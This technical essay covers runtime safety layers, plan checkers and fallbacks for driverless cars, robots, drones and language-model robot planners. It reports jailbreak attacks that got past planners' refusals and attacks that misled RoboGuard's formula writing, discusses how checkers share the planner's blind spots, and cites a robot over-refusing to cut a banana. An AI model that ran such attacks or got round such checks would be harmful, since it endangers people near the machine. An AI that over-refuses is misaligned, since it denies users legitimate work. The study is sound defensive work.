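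The guarantee assumes that the brakes deliver *b*, that the distance and speed readings are right, and that the filter updates fast enough. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2 m/s². At 20 metres from the wall, it already needs 25 metres to stop, yet the filter still calculates 7.5 metres to spare and commands gentle braking. Even with full braking from that moment, the car would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

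Engineers can allow for such errors by putting the worst plausible values into the formula. If the distance reading could be 3 metres too high, they subtract 3 metres from it, and the limit at a reading of 20 metres becomes −2.2 m/s². The margin makes the car brake earlier every time, including the many times when the reading is accurate.

### How closely a car may follow

Other cars move, so a driverless car also needs an assumption about what the driver in front might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes the worst within stated bounds. The car in front brakes as hard as a car can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum. The safe gap is

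*v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*min) − *v*front²/(2*b*max),

where ρ is the response time and *a* the acceleration during it. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*min = 4 m/s² and *b*max = 8 m/s². The car behind covers 10.25 metres before it brakes, by which time it is doing 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be about 40.4 metres, or two seconds of driving.

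A car that keeps this gap, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, won't hit the car in front as long as the assumptions hold. It can still be hit from behind. Another driver can also cut into the gap and leave it too short. RSS then requires the car to respond, but can't guarantee that it will have enough room.

The required gap depends most on the braking assumptions. On snow, the car behind might manage only 2 m/s². The gap would then have to be 95.5 metres if the car in front could still brake at 8 m/s², but only 20.5 metres if snow limited both cars to 2 m/s². An engineer who assumes that both cars have the same grip gets a short gap, which is dangerous if the car in front has better tyres.

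### Robots near people

For robots, the corresponding method is speed-and-separation monitoring, which the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets out for machines that share a workspace with people. The robot has to stop before a person walking towards it can reach it. The required separation is

*S* = *v*h(*t*r + *t*s) + *v*r*t*r + *B* + *C* + *Z*.

The person walks at speed *v*h during the robot's reaction time *t*r and stopping time *t*s. The robot moves at speed *v*r while it reacts, then travels a further distance *B* as it stops. *C* is how far a hand could reach past the sensor's detection zone before the sensor registers it, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

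Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. The person covers 64 centimetres, and the arm covers 10 while reacting and 15 while stopping. With 10 centimetres for *C* and 5 for *Z*, the separation has to be 1.04 metres. If the arm moves at half the speed and stops in half the time, about 64 centimetres is enough. Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so the assumed walking speed matters. A child running at 3 m/s would need 1.6 metres from the faster arm.

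The formula also shows why this method can't help a robot pick up a cup 12 centimetres from a colleague's hand. *C* and *Z* alone come to 15 centimetres, so the arm may not move at any speed. The robot has to wait for the hand to withdraw, or its designers have to accept that contact may happen and limit the arm's speed and force so that it doesn't injure anyone.

This kind of safety layer suits a vision-language-action model because it can run much faster than the model and stop a robot arm partway through a chunk of movement. But it needs its own way of detecting people. Factories often use a safety laser scanner, which doesn't depend on the planner's cameras.

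### Fences and other aircraft

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the drone's software prevents it from crossing. The software uses the same stopping calculation. At its full speed of 25 m/s, the drone in the earlier example would overshoot a contingency volume 50 metres deep. The software can prevent this by limiting the drone's speed towards the boundary to about 17 m/s. At that speed, the drone needs 17 metres for the one-second delay, 30 for braking and 3 for position error, a total of 50 metres. The drone can still fly along the boundary at full speed.

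A fixed-wing drone can't brake to a halt, so it has to turn before it reaches the boundary. At 25 m/s in a 45-degree bank, its turning radius is about 64 metres. It has to begin turning at least that far from the boundary, and earlier if it needs time to roll into the turn. Its safe fallback is to fly in a circle, and the whole circle has to fit inside the fence. These calculations assume still air and correct satellite positioning. A 30-metre error in the drone's estimated position shifts the fence it actually follows by 30 metres.

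To avoid the ground or other aircraft, a drone can compare a few prepared escape manoeuvres with a terrain map or with the other aircraft's expected path. Hobbs and colleagues describe versions of Auto GCAS for small drones that consider three or more manoeuvres. A popular rule is to wait until only one would still work and then use it. This interferes with the planner as little as possible, but it leaves no other manoeuvre to try if the prediction is wrong.

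### Letting a learned model set the limits

Fixed safety limits are either too loose for snow or too strict for a dry road. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual arrangement by having a vision-language model adjust the limits while a conventional controller drives the car within them.

Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in the front camera's image. A table converts the surface label into a grip value, which is 0.8 for dry road, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow. The other three labels give a visibility score. The safety envelope combines an RSS following distance, which grows as visibility falls, with a limit on the total grip that braking and steering can use.

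The shared limit on steering and braking matters because tyres have only so much grip. At a grip value of 0.2, the available acceleration is about 1.96 m/s². A car taking a bend of 100 metres' radius at 50 km/h uses practically all of that to steer, leaving little for braking. At 43 km/h, it still has about 1.3 m/s² for braking. The controller therefore has to slow the car before the bend.

Yang and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator, with the car in front braking hard to a stop. The adaptive version succeeded in all 54 runs, on dry, wet and snowy roads. The same envelope with its values fixed for a dry, clear day succeeded in 81.5% of runs overall, but in only half of those on snow, where the car usually slid out of its lane. A third design, in which a vision-language model adjusted the car's driving style without this envelope, succeeded in 75.9% of runs overall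 and half of those on snow.

The adaptive car drove more slowly and left longer gaps mainly in poor conditions. On an open road it averaged 58.8 km/h when dry and 44 km/h on snow, about a quarter slower. When following another car, it left 24 metres on a clear day, the same as the fixed envelope, and 48 metres on the darkest night. The design that adjusted only driving style left about 51 metres in all conditions. It was more cautious than the adaptive car on clear days but less safe on snow.

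Fifty-four successes are encouraging, but a true failure rate of about 5% could produce them even if the runs were independent. The larger weakness is that the limits depend on correct labels. The model misclassified the road surface in 0.57% of test images. With an update every two seconds, that would be about ten wrong labels an hour if errors were spread evenly. Most would be harmless, but a car that labels snow as dry road has the same limits as the version that failed half its runs. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, so the error rate will probably be higher on real roads. Labels are also delayed, because images are two seconds apart and each takes 1.18 seconds to process. At 90 km/h, a car could travel almost 80 metres before a change that has just come into view affects its limits.

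Wheel-slip sensors could catch some of these mistakes, but only once the car was on the slippery surface. It would also help to let the model tighten the limits freely but loosen them only when another sensor's readings supported the change.

None of these tests put a safety layer around a vision-language-action model controlling a real machine. These models most need such a layer, but the published evidence that it works for them lags well behind the mathematics. Al-Refai and colleagues list the limited integration of formal verification and runtime monitoring as a gap in all four fields they surveyed.

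### False alarms and bad data

A safety layer that intervenes too often can lead people to switch it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls an aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do this. The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To find out what counted as interference, they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted before the time to spare fell below this threshold, so the system can take over after that point without interfering.

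False alarms can outnumber real ones when the planner is good. If a planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, 100 of every 101 interventions will be unnecessary. On a freeway, where a sudden stop is itself dangerous, a less sensitive monitor could make the car safer overall.

Bad data is harder to handle, because a safety layer can turn it into a dangerous action. Hobbs and colleagues note that a navigation fault must not be able to make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and doesn't activate if something it depends on has failed. ASTM's input manager similarly rejects values that are out of range or inconsistent with one another.

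These checks catch a compass heading of 400 degrees, but not a pedestrian missing from the list of objects, because a list without a pedestrian looks normal. The layer would then calculate a safe distance to everything except the pedestrian. In practice, a proof that the car is safe whatever the planner does therefore depends on perception being right.

### Hazards without a distance

Some dangerous commands, such as throwing someone's tablets in the bin or driving a car into a closed lane, don't break any limit on distance, speed or force. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty orders, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex layer that checked only driving safety detected none of the faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no layer.

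Engineers can sometimes turn a hazard like this into one that a safety layer can handle. A geofence can enforce California's freeway ban, or a planned road closure if the road authority publishes its coordinates before the closure begins. But when a police officer steps into the road and waves traffic away, the layer has no boundary to enforce until the car's software has interpreted the gesture.

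## Checking the plans of a language-model planner

Suppose someone asks a household robot to warm up a plate of leftovers with a fork on it. The robot lifts the plate slowly, keeps well clear of everyone in the kitchen, puts the plate in the microwave and presses start. The fork could spark and start a fire, but a safety layer that limits speed, force and distance wouldn't intervene, because every movement stays within its limits.

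Robots already make mistakes like this. When Robocurve, a company that evaluates AI-controlled robots in physical settings, tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model refused to stab a baby doll but put a can on a lit hob and a tool in a toaster, according to Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*, which relays a Telegraph report. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that across Robocurve's tests, robots exceeded the accepted level of risk 27% of the time, and 88% when the testers blurred the camera images.

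A plan checker accepts or rejects a planner's steps before the robot carries them out. Developers can also train the planner to avoid dangerous steps, or design it to prompt a person for input when its uncertainty is high.

### Turning rules into logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about what may happen and in what order. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not": G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". The microwave rule becomes

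G(metal_inside → ¬switch_on),

or "at every step, if metal is inside, do not switch on". Software converts the formula into an automaton, which here has two states, "rule kept" and "rule broken". The checker goes through the plan one step at a time. Opening the door, putting in the plate and fork, and closing the door all leave the automaton in "rule kept". Switching on with the fork inside moves it to "rule broken", so the checker rejects the plan.

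*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write safety formulas because engineers can't write them by hand for every kitchen. Engineers give the model a few general rules, a list of the robot's functions, and a map of the places and objects the robot has detected. The model works through each rule and writes formulas for that scene. For example, "do not harm anyone" might become a ban on driving to the spot where a person is standing. If the planner's steps break a formula, RoboGuard replaces them with a plan that satisfies the safety formulas alone. The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's request, so a malicious user can't use the request to make it ignore the rules.

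Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a planner that used GPT-4o. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, and worded each in ten ways. They then used an automated attack to search for prompts that would get past the planner's own refusals. In simulation, 92.3% of these attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and 2.3% succeeded with it. RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it blocked all 35 attacks. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's formulas and map succeeded 5.2% of the time.

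The paper also proves that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but not that the formulas are right. If the robot's map leaves out the fork, nothing in the map would lead the model to write a formula about it.

In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues try to make the translation of commands into logic more reliable and apply the logic while the planner is still writing the plan. A language model rewords the user's command in 20 ways, and a second model translates each version into ten formulas. Software groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and uses the largest group. The planner then chooses one step at a time. Suppose it gives room A a 75% chance of being next, room B 19% and room D 4%, but the drone must not enter A before B. Software sets the chance of A to zero, so the planner cannot choose it next, and rescales the others, which raises B to 76% and D to 16%.

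In simulated drone flights with up to five such rules, 95.2% of SELP's plans obeyed the rules, compared with 37.6% of GPT-4's. SELP's plans still visited all the required rooms. An earlier system, from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), makes the language model retry whenever a step breaks a rule. In the same test, 84.4% of its plans obeyed the rules, and it took 28 seconds to plan, compared with about six for SELP. These scores measure obedience to the user, though, and SELP will enforce a user's command even if it is dangerous.

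Voting raised the accuracy of SELP's drone translations from 88.4% to 98%. If the errors in the 200 translations had been independent, the vote would almost never have been wrong. So the remaining 2% are probably commands that the model mistranslates most of the time, and more votes won't fix those.

### When the formula is wrong

A wrong formula can make the checker enforce a hazard instead of preventing it. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) gave RoboGuard a request to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote a formula that forbade switching the oven off, and the plan passed. In another test, an attacker wanted the robot to unplug a carbon monoxide detector and put it on a closet shelf. The formulas banned switching the detector off but not removing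 it, and one of them required it to end up on the shelf.

RuleGraph, a plan checker, tries to remove the harmful part of a request and complete the rest. It splits the request into parts, discards the dangerous ones and sets a goal from what remains. It then writes a separate plan for each relevant rule and merges the plans in pairs. A language model judges every plan along the way without seeing the planner's justification, so the justification can't persuade it to accept a bad plan.

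The team compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard and SafePlan, a checker that screens the request and then compares the plan with a set of conditions. One test used 70 purely harmful requests, and the other used 97 longer requests, most of which mixed harmless tasks with one attack.

| Checker | Harm in 70 purely harmful requests | Harm in 97 longer requests | Longer requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
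| None | 98.6% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed every request in a separate set of 40 safe ones. These results are good, but the tests were small. With no harm in 97 requests, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%, and with no wrong refusals in 40, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be about 7%. The team also wrote the longer requests itself, to expose the weakness that RuleGraph was meant to fix.

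The extra checking takes time. With eight relevant rules, RuleGraph may need to write eight plans, then merge them into four, two and finally one, for a total of 15. Each plan needs at least one model call to write and one to judge. If each call takes a second and RuleGraph processes the plans at each level in parallel, this adds at least eight seconds before the robot moves.

### Principles in ordinary language

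LTL needs a symbol for everything a rule mentions. A robot constitution instead states its rules in ordinary language, and a model reads them before judging an instruction. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated constitutions from everyday scenes. They took images from robots and body-worn cameras, used AI models to add a hazard such as a chainsaw, and had a model write rules against the dangerous things a robot might then do. The process also included a step to find situations in which a rule would give a bad result and amend the rule.

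They also built the ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's judgement of instructions with people's. Some of its questions come from American hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% with the constitution that did best overall. With Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, the figure was 85.1%. The difference was much larger when the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, with 33.6% agreement without a constitution and 80.9% with the best one. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers asked the model a vaguer question when it had no constitution.

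Agreement measures judgement, and it counts missed dangers and wrong refusals together. In a live demonstration, one model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Like a safety layer's false alarms, wrong refusals can outnumber correct ones. If one household request in 1,000 is dangerous, a checker that stops 88% of the dangerous requests and refuses 1% of the safe ones will make about 11 wrong refusals for every dangerous request it stops.

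The best constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, which makes it slow to use and hard for people to review. A constitution of about 12,500 characters scored only two percentage points lower on the average of the normal and reversed tests.

Developers can also train a model on such examples instead of relying only on its prompt. Google did this with the reasoning models in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) and reports that the training helped them withstand prompts that reverse good and bad. However, nobody can read or edit a principle that exists only in the model's weights.

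A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can apply safety rules to a particular robot. In one question, the model must point to the objects that a robot with a payload of 10 kilograms per arm can lift. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that models did worse with images, video and actions than with text. Smaller models that can run on the robot also scored lower than large cloud models, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots. A developer may therefore have to choose between a checker that responds quickly and one that recognises more dangers.

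Google added two more tests in 2026. In July it released ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a robot refuses risky actions or asks a person for help when it should, according to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*. ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November, with 1,500 prompts designed to make a robot do something dangerous. UA.News reports a safety rate of 98.8% for a system using Gemini 4 Argon and 73.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Over 1,500 prompts, those rates would mean 18 and about 400 failures, respectively. These are Google's results on its own benchmark, and a robot that refused every request would score 100%.

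### Training under a cost limit

Developers also try to make vision-language-action models (VLAs) themselves more cautious. SafeVLA, which Borong Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives the robot a reward *r* for progress and a cost *c* for unsafe events. In its basic form, the training problem is to

maximise E[Σ*r*] subject to E[Σ*c*] ≤ *d*,

where E means the average over many attempts and *d* is the highest average cost that the developers will accept per task. The usual way to solve this is to maximise

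E[Σ*r*] − λ(E[Σ*c*] − *d*)

and to raise the penalty λ whenever the average cost is above *d*. Suppose a fast way of clearing a table earns a reward of 1 at an average cost of 0.2, and a slower way earns 0.8 at a cost of 0.05. With λ = 1, the fast way scores better, by 0.8 to 0.75 before adding the same λ*d* to both. With λ = 5, it scores 0 and the slower way scores 0.55, so training favours the slower way.

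The limit applies only to the average. If each collision counts as 1 and *d* is 0.1, a robot meets the limit whether it has one collision in every ten tasks or completes 99 tasks without a collision and has ten in the hundredth. *VLSA* (2025) points out that this kind of training also enforces no constraints while the robot is working, and therefore adds a control barrier function to prevent collisions.

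*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that training against an average safety cost often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method instead trains a second network to estimate, from camera images, whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Training then rewards progress on the task when the robot is well inside the safe region, and getting back to safety when it is near the edge. Over five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA's total safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, though not zero. Its success rate was also 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, so the extra safety didn't come from doing less.

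Training can penalise only what the developers' safety measure covers. ShieldVLA gets its safety scores from a vision-language model with a written rubric, so hazards that the model doesn't recognise are not penalised. *SafeDojo* (2026) lets a VLA practise in scenes predicted by a video model, which avoids real accidents during training. Its safety measure is the predicted risk of collision, so it can miss other hazards, such as a robot putting a fork in a microwave.

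### Asking a person

An instruction doesn't always make clear which action is right. For example, someone might say "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the planner list possible actions and give each a probability. The robot rules out the unlikely ones. If one action remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks for help.

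A method called conformal prediction determines how unlikely an action must be before the robot can ignore it. Developers might collect 99 situations in which they know the right action and record the probability the planner gave that action in each one. To keep the right action at least 90% of the time, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. If the threshold is 0.15 and the planner gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, the robot keeps both as options and asks which one to use.

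The 90% guarantee holds even if the planner's probabilities are badly wrong, because a poor planner gets a lower threshold and has to ask for help more often. But it holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the 99 calibration situations. If developers calibrate a robot in one set of kitchens, the guarantee doesn't apply in a home with different objects and habits.

For safety, 90% is also low. To allow at most one error in 1,000, developers need at least 999 calibration situations. With fewer, the method has to keep every action on the list, so the robot always asks. Because errors add up over a task, KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks instead of single steps. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) applies conformal prediction to temporal-logic tasks and puts ordinary language inside the formulas so they need fewer symbols.

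When this method is too cautious, the planner asks unnecessary questions instead of wrongly refusing. The method's main weakness is that the planner can be confidently wrong. If the planner hasn't detected the fork on the plate, it may give "put the plate in the microwave" a probability of 0.99 and never ask.

### The verification gap

A safety layer's approval shows that a movement stays within its physical limits, but not that the movement is part of a sound plan. Because of this verification gap, a layer that checked only driving safety missed every faulty order in Tsai and Hariri's simulations. Checking only the plan is not enough either, because a checker can correctly approve "put the plate on the counter" and the arm can still knock over a glass on the way. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* accordingly treats semantic, physical and operational safety as separate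 layers of protection.

Like an ODD monitor, a plan checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the planner. Suppose a planner proposes something unsafe once in 1,000 decisions and the checker misses 5% of those proposals. Then one decision in 20,000 is unsafe and gets through, which is one every 40 days for a robot that makes 500 decisions a day. If the checker has some of the same gaps in its knowledge as the planner and therefore misses half of the unsafe proposals, one decision in 2,000 is unsafe and gets through, or one every four days. A checker could miss about half by failing to catch the 47% of unsafe proposals that come from those shared gaps, even if it caught 95% of the rest.

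The most relevant miss rate is the share of the planner's own unsafe proposals that the checker fails to catch, and it is slow to measure. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 5%, the checker would have to catch 59 unsafe proposals in a row. A planner that makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 decisions would need about 59,000 decisions to produce that many.

The published tests probably understate how serious shared blind spots are. Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o for both the planner and the model that writes the formulas, and Taheri and colleagues used it in every part of every system in their main comparison. Using the same model for both can work well against attacks, because an attacker has to make the planner accept something that GPT-4o would normally recognise as harmful, and a second copy that never receives the attacker's prompt can still recognise it. But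 if GPT-4o has not learned that a plate's gold rim is metal, neither copy will flag the problem. Ravichandran and colleagues call attacks a worst case, but their checker may be less likely to catch a mistake that the planner makes without being attacked.

Checking plans with a model different from the planner, or with rules written by specialists, should help. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, concludes that systems doing specialised work need knowledge of their field as well as general common sense. Like any monitor, the checker also needs its own information about the scene.

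Delay limits where a checker can be useful. A robot that is about to warm up dinner can wait six seconds for approval, but a robot moving at 1 m/s travels six metres in that time. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that even a correct safety decision can come too late in fast-moving situations. A plan can also become unsafe after the checker approves it, so RoboGuard checks again as the robot's map changes. In one test, an attacker told the robot to find a person and drive into them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while there was nobody on its map, then wrote a rule against approaching the person after the robot detected them.

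A pure VLA may produce no plan to check, only the next chunk of movement, and the first half-second of putting a fork in a microwave looks much like the first half-second of putting it in a drawer. Developers can train the VLA to write out a plan before it moves, but a checker can rely on that plan only if the movement follows it. It is more dependable to have a separate planner give the VLA one short task at a time and to check each task. This works only if the tasks are small. A checker can reject "switch on the microwave with the fork inside", but it can do little with "make dinner", because the VLA would choose any dangerous steps itself.

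## Choosing the fallback and the human's role

When a plan checker rejects a step or a safety layer overrides the planner, the machine needs a fallback. Usually it stops or asks a person for help. These are sensible defaults, but both have gone wrong on public roads.

Engineers call the state at the end of a fallback the minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates how safe this state is. The car industry defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so a stopped car can qualify even if another option would have been safer.

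### Stopping in lane or pulling over

A car doing 65 mph on a freeway can stop in its lane in about ten seconds and 140 metres by braking at 3 m/s², which requires little more than working brakes. To pull over, it also needs steering, a view of the traffic beside it and a shoulder to stop on.

Whether a car should stop in its lane or drive on to the shoulder depends on what has failed. Suppose a car stopped in a live traffic lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, and a recovery crew takes 20 minutes to arrive. The total risk is about 2%. If one of several lidars has failed, driving for a minute to reach the shoulder might carry a risk of only 0.01%, so the car should pull over. If the car can no longer detect what is in front of it, that minute might carry a risk of 5%, so it should stop in its lane. These figures are invented, but a developer needs real ones to rank the options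 for each kind of failure.

The developer also has to show that the car can reach the chosen state from anywhere it may drive. Suppose a backup computer can steer the car along its lane at 15 m/s for 60 seconds after the main computer fails, which is enough to cover 900 metres. On a two-kilometre bridge with no shoulder, a failure in the first 1,100 metres would leave the car stranded on the bridge. The developer could extend the backup's running time to the roughly 133 seconds needed to cross the whole bridge, remove the bridge from the car's ODD, or accept a stop in lane there and plan for it.

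A stopped car can also become harmful over time. In July 2026, robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A car in a jam therefore needs to leave for a parking place while it still has enough charge to get there.

### The Cruise pull-over

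On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, set off from a San Francisco traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

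Koopman uses two investigations that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. Its software had lost track of her and classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over one-twentieth of a second after stopping. She was trapped underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already on its way to the kerb. It made its final stop at 8.8 seconds because its software detected a slipping wheel. It might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

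The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The car carried out its fallback as designed, so this was a functional insufficiency. The car was right to stop at first, but pulling over afterwards was safe only if nobody was underneath. The collision had made that hard to detect because the car's body blocked its lidars' view of the area. Its side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not classify them as part of a person.

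*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a car should wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. In the Cruise crash, a wait of 15 or 20 seconds might have been enough, though it would have blocked one lane of a 25 mph street. On a freeway, the same wait could get the car hit from behind, so the rule has to depend on the road and on how likely it is that the car has hit a person.

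Practice still varies. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote agent called 911 after a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, and only later directed the car to the kerb. Yet Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it designs its cars to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from an agent. A car that pulls over after a collision needs a dependable way to detect someone underneath it.

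Cruise then made matters worse by not pointing out the dragging to officials. A Quinn Emanuel law firm report released by Cruise (2024) found that the company's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, staff played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company eventually stopped operating.

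### Robots that fall when they stop

A robot's usual fallback is a protective stop, which halts its movement when a person comes too close or a fault appears. Most fixed arms have brakes that clamp when the power goes off, so cutting the power holds the arm in place. This works well unless the arm has pinned someone's hand against a bench, because the brakes would keep the hand trapped. Designers can instead stop the arm but keep its motors powered, so that it can back away.

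A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If a robot 1.7 metres tall loses power while leaning five degrees, and falls like a rigid pole, it reaches the floor in a little over a second and its head lands at about 7 m/s. To stay clear, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would have to be almost four metres away when it lost power, compared with about one metre for the fixed arm in the earlier example. An emergency-stop button that only cut the power could make the robot fall on the person who pressed it.

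It would be safer for the robot to kneel or sit before it switches off. If this takes two seconds and 500 watts, the robot needs a reserve of only 1,000 joules, or less than 0.3 watt-hours. It is harder to keep enough joints and control software working after the fault. The robot may also have no safe way to get down if it is halfway up a staircase or carrying a pan of hot oil. The developer has to add another fallback for those situations or keep the robot out of them.

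### Drones that lose their link

A drone that loses its radio link to the pilot can't receive instructions, so operators choose a lost-link procedure before take-off, usually from four options.

| Response | What the drone needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover and wait for the link | Position fix, spare battery | Uses up the energy needed to get home |
| Return to the launch site | Position fix, clear route, battery for the whole trip | Wind, obstacles and other aircraft on the way |
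| Land nearby | A landing place free of people | The drone mistakes a road or garden for an empty space |
| Terminate the flight by cutting the motors or opening a parachute | A device that works when the main system has failed | The drone comes down wherever momentum and wind take it |

Suppose a drone is three kilometres from home and flies back at an airspeed of 15 m/s into a 5 m/s headwind. The trip home takes five minutes. With a minute of hovering first and a minute to land, the drone needs seven minutes of battery, or 8.4 with a 20% reserve. If the wind rises to 10 m/s, the trip alone takes ten minutes. If the drone first does this calculation when the link fails, it may already have too little energy to get home. It therefore has to keep recalculating during normal flight and turn back, or choose a closer landing place, while it still has enough.

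Flight termination is mainly for a drone about to leave the area where it may fly. If a drone cuts its motors at a height of 100 metres while flying at 25 m/s, it falls for 4.5 seconds and travels about 113 metres forwards, ignoring air resistance. Under a parachute that descends at 5 m/s, it takes 20 seconds to land and drifts 160 metres in an 8 m/s wind. The parachute reduces the force of impact but requires a wider buffer on the ground. The drone also needs an onboard trigger or a separate radio link, because the pilot can't send the termination command over a failed link.

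Fixed procedures like these are better than a response generated by a learned planner, because the drone's pilot and the pilots of nearby aircraft need to know where a drone that has lost contact will go. The planner could sometimes find a more efficient response, such as finishing the inspection first, but it would be harder to predict.

### Four jobs for a person

People can help a machine in four ways, and each makes different demands on them.

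| Role | Time | Information | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The machine must be able to wait | The proposed step and what it could affect | One person for a few slow machines |
| Supervising | A few seconds to notice and intervene | A continuous view of the surroundings and the machine's intentions | One person for one or a few machines |
| Answering questions remotely | The machine must be safe while it waits | Clear images and enough context for the question | One person for dozens of machines, if they rarely ask at once |
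| Taking over | Almost no delay, unless the machine is stationary or very slow | Live video and the machine's condition | One person per machine until it is clear |

Human approval suits a robot that makes a few important decisions. If a household robot makes 500 decisions a day and each takes ten seconds to review, someone has to spend 83 minutes a day reviewing them. If only one in 1,000 is unsafe, that person will see an unsafe decision every two days on average and will probably start approving out of habit.

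A supervisor has less to click but must stay alert for rare dangers. If they need five seconds to notice a problem and react, a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres in that time. Taking over remotely adds connection delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels almost nine metres in that time at 65 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Tesla lets its operators take direct control only when a car is doing 2 mph or less, and then limits it to 10 mph.

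Most driverless car companies rely mainly on remote assistance. In letters to the senator, Aurora (2026) and six other companies said that the car requests information or advice, and its own software decides whether to use the reply. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is a good requirement for any machine that requests human help, because people can help without safety depending on a quick reply, though it doesn't protect against a wrong one.

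### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then passed the bus while children were boarding, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

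Three other vehicles had passed the bus when the Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had recalled the software in December over the same kind of violation.

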